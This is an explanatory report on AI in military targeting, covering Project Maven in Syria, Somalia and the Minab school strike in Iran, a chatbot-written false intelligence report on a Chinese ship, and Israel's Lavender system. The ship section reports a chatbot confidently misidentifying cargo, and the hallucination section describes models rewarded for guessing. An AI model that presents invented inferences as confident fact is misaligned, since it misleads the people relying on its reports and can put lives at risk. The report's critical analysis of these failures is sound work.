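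No later accuracy figure appears to be public. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The models may well have improved a great deal since 2024, but officials' claims about Maven in that war mostly concern speed. In an interview with Hendrix, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson cites Central Command's statement that AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. She adds that the high number of targets struck need not be due to AI.

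Manson also writes that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel and intelligence officer who ran Project Maven day to day, put much of his effort into bypassing the intelligence organisation and delivering AI straight to the people who run operations. This saves time, but it could also mean that fewer trained image analysts see a label before somebody acts on it.

### The strike at Barisha

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a man named Barakat home from an olive press where all three had worked that day. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander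 then called in an attack. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

On this account, the image recognition worked, because Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. But a commander cannot tell from the label "vehicle" who is inside or where they are going, and somebody had to decide that this one was a threat. A more accurate detector would also have detected the vehicle, so Maven's accuracy figures have little bearing on the case. The detection did draw attention to a car that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

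The evidence comes from Manson's book, which revealed Maven's role only in 2026, and from Barakat's account to the US broadcaster NPR. The US military rejected his claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) is the Airwars edition of a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm from military action. Drawing on Manson's work, Shabibi reports that Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. He compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts.

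| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. The minimum toll per strike also rose, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher toll per strike for about 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians is weak evidence about accuracy because it rests on about nine such strikes in the first period and just over 30 in the second, and a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

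Maven could have contributed to civilian deaths without making any recognition errors. Its purpose was to find more targets and speed up targeting, and Shabibi considers the rise in strikes consistent with this. If a system doubles the number of strikes and each strike is as dangerous to civilians as before, twice as many civilians die.

But the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised the number of strikes and deaths without AI. The looser rules began about nine months before Maven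 arrived, so they already covered more than a third of the "before" period. Comparing those nine months with the following year would be fairer, though it would involve even fewer strikes.

Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months that did not could help isolate Maven's effect, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi accepts that the data cannot establish Maven's role. He claims more firmly that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that AI reduces harm or makes targeting more accurate. The Somali counts give this only limited support, because the change in the rules could have hidden a modest benefit, such as ten deaths prevented by Maven.

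Distribution shift does not obviously explain the deaths in Somalia. Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country, so its terrain was better represented in the training data than most. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known conflicts. She writes that "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high" there. This suggests that the military tried out immature software where it expected mistakes to have the least serious consequences for itself, though not necessarily for Somalis.

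The death counts are disputed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, whereas US forces have confirmed five deaths. The low estimate is less than the 104 deaths (25 + 79) in just the four years Shabibi compares. Airwars' estimate includes only declared or likely US actions for which it rated the reporting as fair or US forces confirmed the harm, so Shabibi's comparison presumably includes some less certain reports.

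The article contains no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson said that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to deterrence and to protecting civilians in war, but the reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, includes no accuracy figure. Readers can also learn little from it about the 2017 models, because Palantir replaced Google as the project's main technology partner only after Google withdrew in 2018.

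## The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city of about 76,000 people near the Strait of Hormuz. American planners had the building on their target list as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. This description was years out of date. The error was already in the military's records, so the strike could have happened without any mistake by an image classifier. But the planners were using Maven, and officials, Palantir and former officers disagree about whether it should have caught the error.

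### The death toll

Nobody has published a final count of the dead, and the reported totals have fallen. Iranian state media at first reported at least 175, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), which carries reporting by the Washington Post. Later in March, Military Times reported at least 168 dead, more than 100 of them under 12, citing UN and Iranian officials.

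In early April, the general prosecutor in Minab announced a death toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the victims: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Reports often describe the school as a girls' school, but 73 of the dead pupils were boys.

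A UN fact-finding mission put the civilian deaths from two American strikes that day at 178 or more, 22 of them in the city of Lamerd, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That leaves 156 for Minab, which matches the prosecutor's number but only weakly confirms it, since the mission may have used that number itself. Bloomberg counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The three additional children may not have been pupils.

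### The Pentagon's unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March but has not published its report. Most of what outsiders know about the inquiry comes from a September 2026 Bloomberg article, for which more than two dozen current and former US officials spoke anonymously. They said flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI contributed to the strike. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays their account at length, but its introduction blames overreliance on AI more strongly than the officials did. Bloomberg probably has the main events right because it had so many sources, but many of them may have been repeating the same unpublished findings, and readers cannot check how the investigators reached them.

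Officials say the inquiry has been nearly complete for months. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still going on. CNN reported that the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review of the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and plan to investigate the department (The Times of Israel, *Democrats set sights on Hegseth as Iran war fuels post-election pressure*). By early December, the Minab report had still not appeared.

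The US government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, and in July he told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. But according to Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing*, the news site Drop Site obtained pictures of missile fragments from the school, and an independent weapons inspector said they all appeared to come from Tomahawks, which Iran is not known to have.

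### From naval compound to school

The school's land had belonged to an IRGC naval unit. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that a wall separating the school from the rest of the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school apparently had separate entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had its own website and was active on social media. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) notes that Reuters found the school in a scan of Iranian business listings.

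An IRGC naval installation remained less than 100 yards away. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the school was on an active cruise missile base. The UN mission found that the missiles were aimed at the school building, and the neighbouring base would not explain that even if it was active.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the analyst recorded them in 2019 in an intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. The note never reached commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its database entry.

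The central database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the GAO reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. When reporters asked about these problems, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both systems, did not address them directly and said its analysts' work was thorough.

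If 1% of the sites in a target database changed use each year (an illustrative rate), about 7% of the entries (1 − 0.99⁷) would be wrong after seven years without checks, or roughly 70 in a list of 1,000. After twenty years, 18% would be wrong. An outdated entry looks the same on the screen as a correct one, so a planner cannot tell them apart unless the date of the last check is visible. A small audit could easily miss the problem too, because with 7% of entries wrong, a random sample of ten has about an even chance of containing no errors.

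It is not clear what the planners saw of the site. The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. But an image from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the football pitch, which were visible in 2018. Perhaps the images were older than reported or lacked detail. Or the school's features may have been visible but nobody recognised them, in which case newer images alone might not have prevented the strike.

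### The target list and the human reviews

Former military leaders told Albergotti that the compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance. Central Command has built its list of such targets over decades, and military lawyers review it. Listing a site is not yet a decision to attack it. According to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, planners preparing for the war prioritized the IRGC's naval forces, which could threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. They entered the Minab site into Maven with other potential targets, and it emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day.

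The New Indian Express reports that negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. A single team working around the clock for five days would have had about seven minutes per target. Several teams presumably shared the work, but each target also had to pass several kinds of review. US forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, told Bloomberg that such haste is harder to justify for planned targets than for targets troops discover while under attack. The United States chose when to begin, so in principle it could have taken longer to review the targets.

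The reviewers included intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and targeteers, who match targets with weapons. Officials said confidence that the site was correctly classified as military remained high at every stage. Staff normally look over each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can have image-recognition software compare old and new satellite pictures pixel by pixel. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anybody requested this for Minab. People with outdated information had little reason to request it, so the software check best suited to finding the error depended on somebody already suspecting one.

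Another procedure, target vetting, is optional and examines whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command vetted this target. If it did, the failure is more troubling, because even a review of the intelligence itself would have accepted the old classification.

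Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team from ten to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The rules did not require a review, though officials said it could have reduced the risk. One person could hardly have studied 1,000 targets in a few days, and even the original team of ten would have had 100 each.

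Hossniyeh Salem, a preschool teacher who survived, told Drop Site that she heard two simultaneous sounds and then an explosion very close. At first she thought the missiles had hit somewhere else, and she told the children to get under the table. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible.

### Why five approvals can be worth little more than one

Suppose that a campaign has 1,000 proposed targets, 10 of which are wrong, and that five people review every target. Each reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss a particular wrong target is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. A wrong target would then pass all five reviews about once in 300 campaigns.

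Now suppose all five reviewers rely on the same database. Eight of the ten wrong entries contain a contradiction that any careful reader would notice, while the other two are consistent but out of date. All five reviewers catch the eight and miss the two. Each still catches 80%, so testing each reviewer individually would give the same result as before. But two wrong targets now get through in every campaign, and a sixth reviewer with the same database would not stop them.

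A commander who sees five approvals and doesn't know about the shared source will be far too confident. In this example, the reviewers never reject a correct target. If their mistakes are independent, a target with five approvals has about a 3 in a million chance of being wrong. If they share the database, they approve 990 correct targets and two wrong ones, so the chance is about 1 in 500.

Real reviews fall somewhere between these extremes, since an imagery specialist may look at a picture that the lawyer never sees. But in the Minab case, none of the reviews corrected the wrong classification. The reviewers were also answering different questions. A lawyer may have considered whether the United States could lawfully attack an IRGC naval facility, and a targeteer which missile would destroy it. Both could answer correctly without asking whether the facility still existed. Somebody had to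 check the classification against a source that did not depend on it, such as a recent photograph, the school's website or the analyst's 2019 note. The missing civilian-harm specialists would have helped only if they had made that check.

### The dispute over Maven's part

Officials told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials do not claim that Maven malfunctioned, and nobody has explained publicly where this expectation came from. If the officials are right, staff may have relied on a check that Maven never performed. A planner who expected that check would take the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence was current.

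A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so, but two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts also said that the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. So Palantir may be right about the contract even if the officials are right about what staff expected. Its statement does not settle whether its employees or training materials encouraged that expectation, or whether the product made it easy to form.

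Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the human analysts who compile target lists. His article, published in March before the reports of the 2019 note, left open whether analysts had missed the school or had failed to add it to the database. The note makes the second more likely, at least for one analyst. Later reporting supports the claim that the error began in human records. Albergotti went further and concluded that the early speculation about AI was wrong. That doesn't follow, because AI can contribute to an accident without introducing the original error.

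It could have done so in at least two ways. Maven may have given the school a high enough priority to be struck on the first day, when staff had the least time to examine it. AI may also have made a list of 1,000 targets possible by cutting hours of work to minutes. Planners with slower tools might have attacked fewer sites or started later, but they might also have attacked the same sites with even less checking. Central Command had kept the compound on file as a military site for years, and it is not clear from the available accounts that the compound would have escaped attack without Maven.

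Albergotti also thinks that AI would probably have avoided the mistake, because it can take in far more information than human reviewers. An internet search would have found the school. This is plausible, but somebody would have had to connect the software to the internet or to recent images and instruct it to look for reasons not to strike. According to Albergotti, the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets rather than to re-examine fixed ones already on its lists. Maven was part of the planning, but none of the accounts mentions a warning from it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

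Investigators could answer much of this from Maven's logs, which should show whether the software proposed the site or only ranked it, what each reviewer opened, how old the images were and whether any warning appeared. Target lists from before Maven would show how highly human planners had ranked the compound. Contracts, training materials and messages between Palantir's staff and Central Command would show what users had reason to expect. Investigators could also test Albergotti's claim by giving the software the information available before the strike, together with several hundred real military sites, and counting how often it flags the school and how often it flags the others. They would need both counts because a system that flagged every target would catch the school but be useless.

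### Palantir's later checking tools

After the strike, Palantir built new tools for Maven to "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target", according to a source who spoke to Bloomberg, as quoted by Hindustan Times. The tools are also meant to flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. Their addition suggests that Maven did not make these checks before, or did not make them well. That fits the company's position that such checks were not its duty, but the new tools also suggest that the check some staff expected was technically feasible.

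Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon appears to have published test results, and the available descriptions do not specify which sources the tools consult. The choice of sources matters more than the sophistication of the software. In the example with 1,000 targets, a tool that uses only the shared database might find the eight contradictory entries, which the human reviewers would have caught anyway, and miss the two that are consistent but out of date. To catch the error at Minab, a tool would have needed the 2019 note, a recent image or public information. Some targeting experts favour checking targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and having a person review any discrepancy.

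Most flags from such a tool would be false alarms, as with the alerts for rare launchers in drone video. If it catches 8 of the 10 wrong targets and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 correct ones, only 8 of its roughly 58 flags are right. Staff could check 58 targets carefully, but they might then stop examining the other 942, including the two wrong ones the tool missed. Staff at Central Command reportedly trusted Maven to find such errors before it had the new tools, and they may well trust it more now.

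### The UN fact-finding mission's conclusion

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a group of experts that the UN Human Rights Council established in 2022, published its findings on the strike in September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had attacked the school and committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The school was clearly identifiable as civilian, and the mission found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the building was the intended point of impact, rather than being hit by a stray missile or damaged in an attack on the base next door. The report is not legally binding, but prosecutors could eventually use its findings in international courts.

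The UN mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and had failed to verify it adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, which carries a Reuters report. This finding does not fit neatly with the account of the outdated database entry. Both could be true, because a report of a commander at an "IRGC facility" sounds more credible than one of a commander at a primary school. But if recent intelligence prompted the attack, updating the database would have been only part of the remedy. The Pentagon's report could clarify this.

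The mission also concluded that the United States went beyond negligence and acted recklessly, because it knew of a substantial risk that it would hit a civilian object. Bloomberg reported that reviewers were highly confident that the site was military. Both accounts could be true, since a commander can believe every entry on a list and still know that many are old and that nobody has had time to check them. Whether that amounts to recklessness depends on what particular commanders knew about the age of their data, and that evidence is not public.

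The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council's work as "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In Gulf News's account, both attacked the council but did not address the evidence about the school. The same mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters, so it is hard to dismiss as a defender of Tehran.

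## The false intelligence report on a Chinese ship in 2026

At Minab, the error was in the military's records before anyone used AI, but later in the same war a chatbot introduced one. In spring 2026, a US intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship but called off the operation shortly before it was due to begin, when officials found that an analyst had used a chatbot to prepare the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

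Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. They relied on four anonymous people familiar with it. Other outlets only repeated CNN's account, and no official inquiry has confirmed it.

### From a cargo list to a boarding party

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and was looking at intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and identified the cargo as nuclear-related. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

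All four sources said the military moved to intercept the ship. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that military aircraft were already in the air.

The report would have seemed believable at the time. In April, the US Navy seized the Touska, an Iranian cargo ship that had called at the Chinese port of Zhuhai. Fox News' *China-linked route exposed after US seizes Iran-bound ship with suspected dual-use cargo* reports that security sources suspected the ship of carrying goods with both civilian and military uses. Nothing public connects the Touska with the false report, but its seizure shows what seizing a ship can involve. The crew ignored warnings for about six hours, then an American destroyer fired into the engine room and marines boarded. China criticised the interception even though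 the ship was Iranian.

One of CNN's sources said the false report "almost started a war". This is an opinion about what China would have done, which is harder to verify than the claim that aircraft were in the air. A boarding could have ended with an apology, but if the Chinese crew had ignored warnings to stop, as the Touska's crew did, Americans might have fired on a Chinese ship because of cargo it was not carrying.

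### What is still unknown

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Retellings differ on how the chatbot got the signals intelligence, which bears on what kind of system it was. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed the intelligence into the chatbot. In Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the system drew on intelligence stored in government databases. If Ynet is right, the chatbot had access to secret files and was almost certainly a government tool. If the analyst entered the material by hand, the chatbot could have been either kind, and using a commercial one would also have meant sending secrets to an outside company.

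The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* says it is unclear whether the analyst used GenAI.mil. The Pentagon had launched that platform for unclassified material only, so secret intelligence should not have been on it. Whether the analyst used it may matter more for security than for accuracy, because the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to a former senior official who spoke to CNN.

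Nobody has published the analyst's question or the chatbot's answer. The chatbot may have invented a cargo item, or read the item correctly and invented its purpose. The analyst may also have asked a leading question. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while most other accounts attribute it to the chatbot. Both descriptions are fair, since the analyst endorsed the chatbot's answer by sending the report. TechRadar points out that it is also unclear what checks the report went through and whether the analyst knew that the chatbot's interpretation was wrong.

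The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, and no official appears to have confirmed or denied its story since. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because the military rarely discusses intelligence reports in public.

### Why language models hallucinate

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In training, it receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that followed. After training on enough text, the model produces fluent sentences and much correct information, because facts that many documents repeat are likely continuations. But the procedure rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true.

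The real cargo is unknown, but suppose a manifest lists high-strength aluminium tubes. Manufacturers use such tubes in aircraft and bicycles, and some kinds also suit centrifuges that enrich uranium. The analyst's documents mention Iran, weapons and a war, so the model might give "centrifuges" a probability of 45%, "aircraft" 30% and "bicycles" 25%. These figures reflect which words tend to occur together, not how likely the buyer is to use the tubes for each purpose. The software selects "centrifuges", and each later sentence must fit that choice, so the model produces a paragraph about uranium enrichment. The paragraph sounds confident, and the analyst cannot see that the alternatives had a combined probability of 55%.

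Giving the model documents helps when they contain the answer, because the model can then copy it. But a manifest usually names the goods without explaining their purpose. If the analyst asks about the purpose, the model can output either a statement that the documents don't establish it or a plausible guess.

Common scoring methods favour guessing. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. A developer who selects models by their scores on such tests will tend to select models that guess. Researchers at OpenAI made this argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025.

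### What a hallucination rate measures

OpenAI illustrated the argument with two of its models' results on SimpleQA, a test of short, deliberately difficult factual questions that the models had to answer from memory.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks first by correct answers, although it made nearly three times as many errors as the other model. If each wrong answer subtracted a point, o4-mini would score −51 (24 − 75) per 100 questions and the other model −4 (22 − 26).

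The more cautious model answered only 48 of every 100 questions, and 26 of those answers were wrong. Its hallucination rate is therefore 26% of all questions, or about 54% of the questions it answered. An analyst who has just received an answer needs the higher figure, because the questions the model declined are no longer relevant.

These 2025 results are for models that have since been overtaken, and they are weak evidence about the ship. Models usually make fewer false statements when they summarise a document than when they answer obscure questions from memory. The analyst's task fell in between, since the chatbot had documents but had to draw an inference from them. To estimate the risk, testers would need to give the same tool many real manifests with known cargoes, including harmless goods that resemble nuclear components, and count the false identifications. Outsiders cannot look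 up a published error rate for the tool because they do not know which one it was.

### What the second use of AI removed

The chatbot's first answer was an unverified lead. Anyone who saw it in a chat window would have known a chatbot wrote it, and could have read the question and asked for evidence. After the analyst had AI rewrite it, the same claim appeared in a format that, according to Ynet, military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable.

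The rewriting may not have added anything false. A model told to put a finding into a standard format normally doesn't check whether the finding is true, so the second use of AI was not an independent check on the first. But rewriting can remove a claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and who or what produced it. It can also make the claim sound more certain. A chatbot might write that certain tubes "could be consistent with" use in centrifuges, and a summary can easily shorten this to "the ship is carrying centrifuge components".

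Combining sources can have a similar effect. A reader of a report that draws on both public information and intercepted signals will probably assume that the two support each other. But the intercepts may have established only the ship's route, while the claim about nuclear components came from the chatbot. Merging the two in a single paragraph makes the claim seem more credible because readers associate it with secret intercepts, even though the intercepts did not support it.

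Formal reports also used to take effort to write, so the format itself was weak evidence of quality. Suppose analysts have 100 leads, half of them sound. When they write reports by hand, they have to go back to the evidence, and they drop 45 of the unsound leads and 5 of the sound ones. Readers receive 50 reports, of which 45, or 90%, are sound. If AI can format any lead in seconds and analysts stop going back to the evidence, readers receive all 100, but only half are sound. The reports look the same as before, so readers may still trust them as if 90% were sound.

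Claims can become exaggerated as people pass them on, even without AI. CNN wrote of components of a nuclear weapons programme, but TechRadar's headline read "nuclear arms on board". Readers can check that headline against CNN's article. The officers who received the intelligence report needed a similar way to check it against the original material.

### What a reader would have needed to see

A more useful report would have separated the claims and given the source of each, the part AI played and the confidence it deserved. With the invented cargo of aluminium tubes, it might have looked like this:

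| Claim | Source | Part played by AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ship is carrying aluminium tubes | Intelligence on the manifest, with a link | None; the analyst read the entry | High, if the manifest is honest |
| Such tubes can be used in centrifuges | A technical reference, with a link | A chatbot found the reference; the analyst checked it | High for some grades; the grade is unknown |
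| These tubes are for a nuclear weapons programme | None | A chatbot inferred it | Low |

An officer could see at once that the only claim without a source is the one that would justify boarding the ship. The first two claims justify further questions, such as which grade of tube the ship is carrying and who ordered it.

Each column has weaknesses. Language models can invent references or cite real documents that do not support the claim, so the links are useful only if somebody opens them. A general notice that "AI assisted with this report" would soon lose its value if nearly every report carried it, like the standing reminder on GenAI.mil to double-check everything. It would also not show whether the chatbot corrected the spelling or identified the cargo. A chatbot's stated confidence is informative only if its calibration on similar questions is known, so the analyst should assign the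 confidence level and give a reason for it.

This would take time, and people use these tools mainly for their speed. But the analyst would not need to document every sentence so thoroughly. In this case, one claim was the reason for sending armed personnel to a Chinese ship, and checking it against the original intelligence would presumably have taken much less effort than preparing the boarding.

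### How officials caught the error

Shortly before the operation, officials took a closer look at the intelligence and discovered that a chatbot had helped produce the report and had misidentified the cargo. Among the retellings, only the Indian Express reports that more experienced analysts checked the underlying information. None of the accounts describes the software giving a warning.

CNN's sources evidently did not explain what prompted the closer look. The military may check the original evidence before every boarding, in which case the procedure worked, though very late. But if one officer happened to be suspicious, the next false report might get through. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials had treated the document as regular intelligence until then, so the first readers apparently did not know about the chatbot or did not think it mattered.

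The error was easier to find than the one at Minab because the original intelligence apparently did not support the report, so comparing the two was enough to reveal it. At Minab, the underlying record was wrong, and a reviewer who checked it would have seen the same wrong information. Officials were also examining one ship rather than 1,000 targets, and the prospect of a clash with China gave them a strong reason to be careful. A false claim in a routine report would probably receive much less attention.

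### Reports of similar errors

One of CNN's sources said hallucinations had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community since these tools became common. Retellings of CNN's report give no further cases or numbers, so the claim is weak evidence of how common such errors are. The claim is plausible, though, given how much staff use the tools. More than 1.3 million people used GenAI.mil in its first five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to Pentagon figures in TechRadar. If only one answer in a million were false and ended up in a report, 20 million prompts would lead to 20 false reports.

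Officials told CNN that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce intelligence quickly, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. That may be true, but it is only their impression. Research described by Defense One (2026) suggests that the problem extends beyond younger analysts. Researchers at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, found that people who use language models spend less and less time scrutinising the results and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong.

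Different parts of the government use different tools under different rules, and officials said there was no single standard for verifying the tools' output. An officer who receives a report from another command may therefore not know what checks that command's analysts apply. One source familiar with military policy said there was "no real guidance" on how keeping a human involved in AI-assisted targeting would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire. In the ship case, a human analyst was involved and still passed the error on.

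## Lavender and bias in selecting people as targets

Lavender is a computer system that the Israeli military uses to handle intelligence about armed groups in the Gaza Strip. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with its Hebrew-language sister site Local Call, reports that the system scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It adds that officers approved bombings of people in their homes after checking little more than the target's sex. The Israeli military denies this. An error in such a score is harder to find than the one in the report on the Chinese ship, because no manifest records who is a militant.

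### What six officers described

The main claims come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) draws on the same testimony, which +972 shared with the newspaper, according to Fortune (2024). The two reports are therefore not independent, and some details come from a single officer.

On 7 October 2023, armed groups led by Hamas, which governed Gaza, killed around 1,200 people in Israel. According to the officers, the Israeli military then decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank. In earlier wars it had attacked only a few dozen senior commanders in this way, and officers had cross-checked the evidence on each one by hand, which they could not do for tens of thousands of junior fighters.

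About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and judged 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. Four of the officers said that Lavender marked some 37,000 people, so a 10% error rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes. A senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking only that the person was male. Other software sent an alert when a marked man came home, and the air force bombed the house. Two officers said the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

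The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, but the approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came at about the end of that period. Another said the military began tracking everyone on Lavender's lists a few weeks later. It is therefore unclear how many of the 37,000 were attacked, or how many strikes relied on a score alone.

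Many of the deaths they describe did not result from misidentification. Officer A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If the air force bombs 100 such houses and kills everyone inside, 1,000 civilians die even if Lavender is right every time. If Lavender is wrong 10% of the time, ten of the marked men are also civilians, so the total rises to 1,010, and ten of the houses contain no militant.

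### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) call Lavender a "general-purpose database" that connects existing intelligence about members of armed groups. In an account last updated in October 2026, they say it is not a list of confirmed militants and an entry in it can't be the sole basis for an attack. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine the evidence independently and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander then weighs the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike.

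A military spokesman, quoted by SpaceWar, likewise said the database was meant to aid human analysis, not replace it. SpaceWar found the distinction unclear. Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of supposed members would in effect be a list of potential targets.

The IDF mostly describe what their procedures require, whereas the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the procedures or had permission to depart from them. The IDF also deny that AI selected targets autonomously, which is consistent with the officers' statement that a person approved each target, though only in seconds. The two accounts do contradict each other on whether a high score and a male voice were enough to approve a target.

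A 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University supports part of the investigation. The speaker, "Colonel Yoav", who commanded the AI centre of the signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, described a system that does more than a database, comparing people with known militants and ranking them by similarity. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that the tool he described was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. The anonymous officers are the only source for the 20-second check and the 10% error rate.

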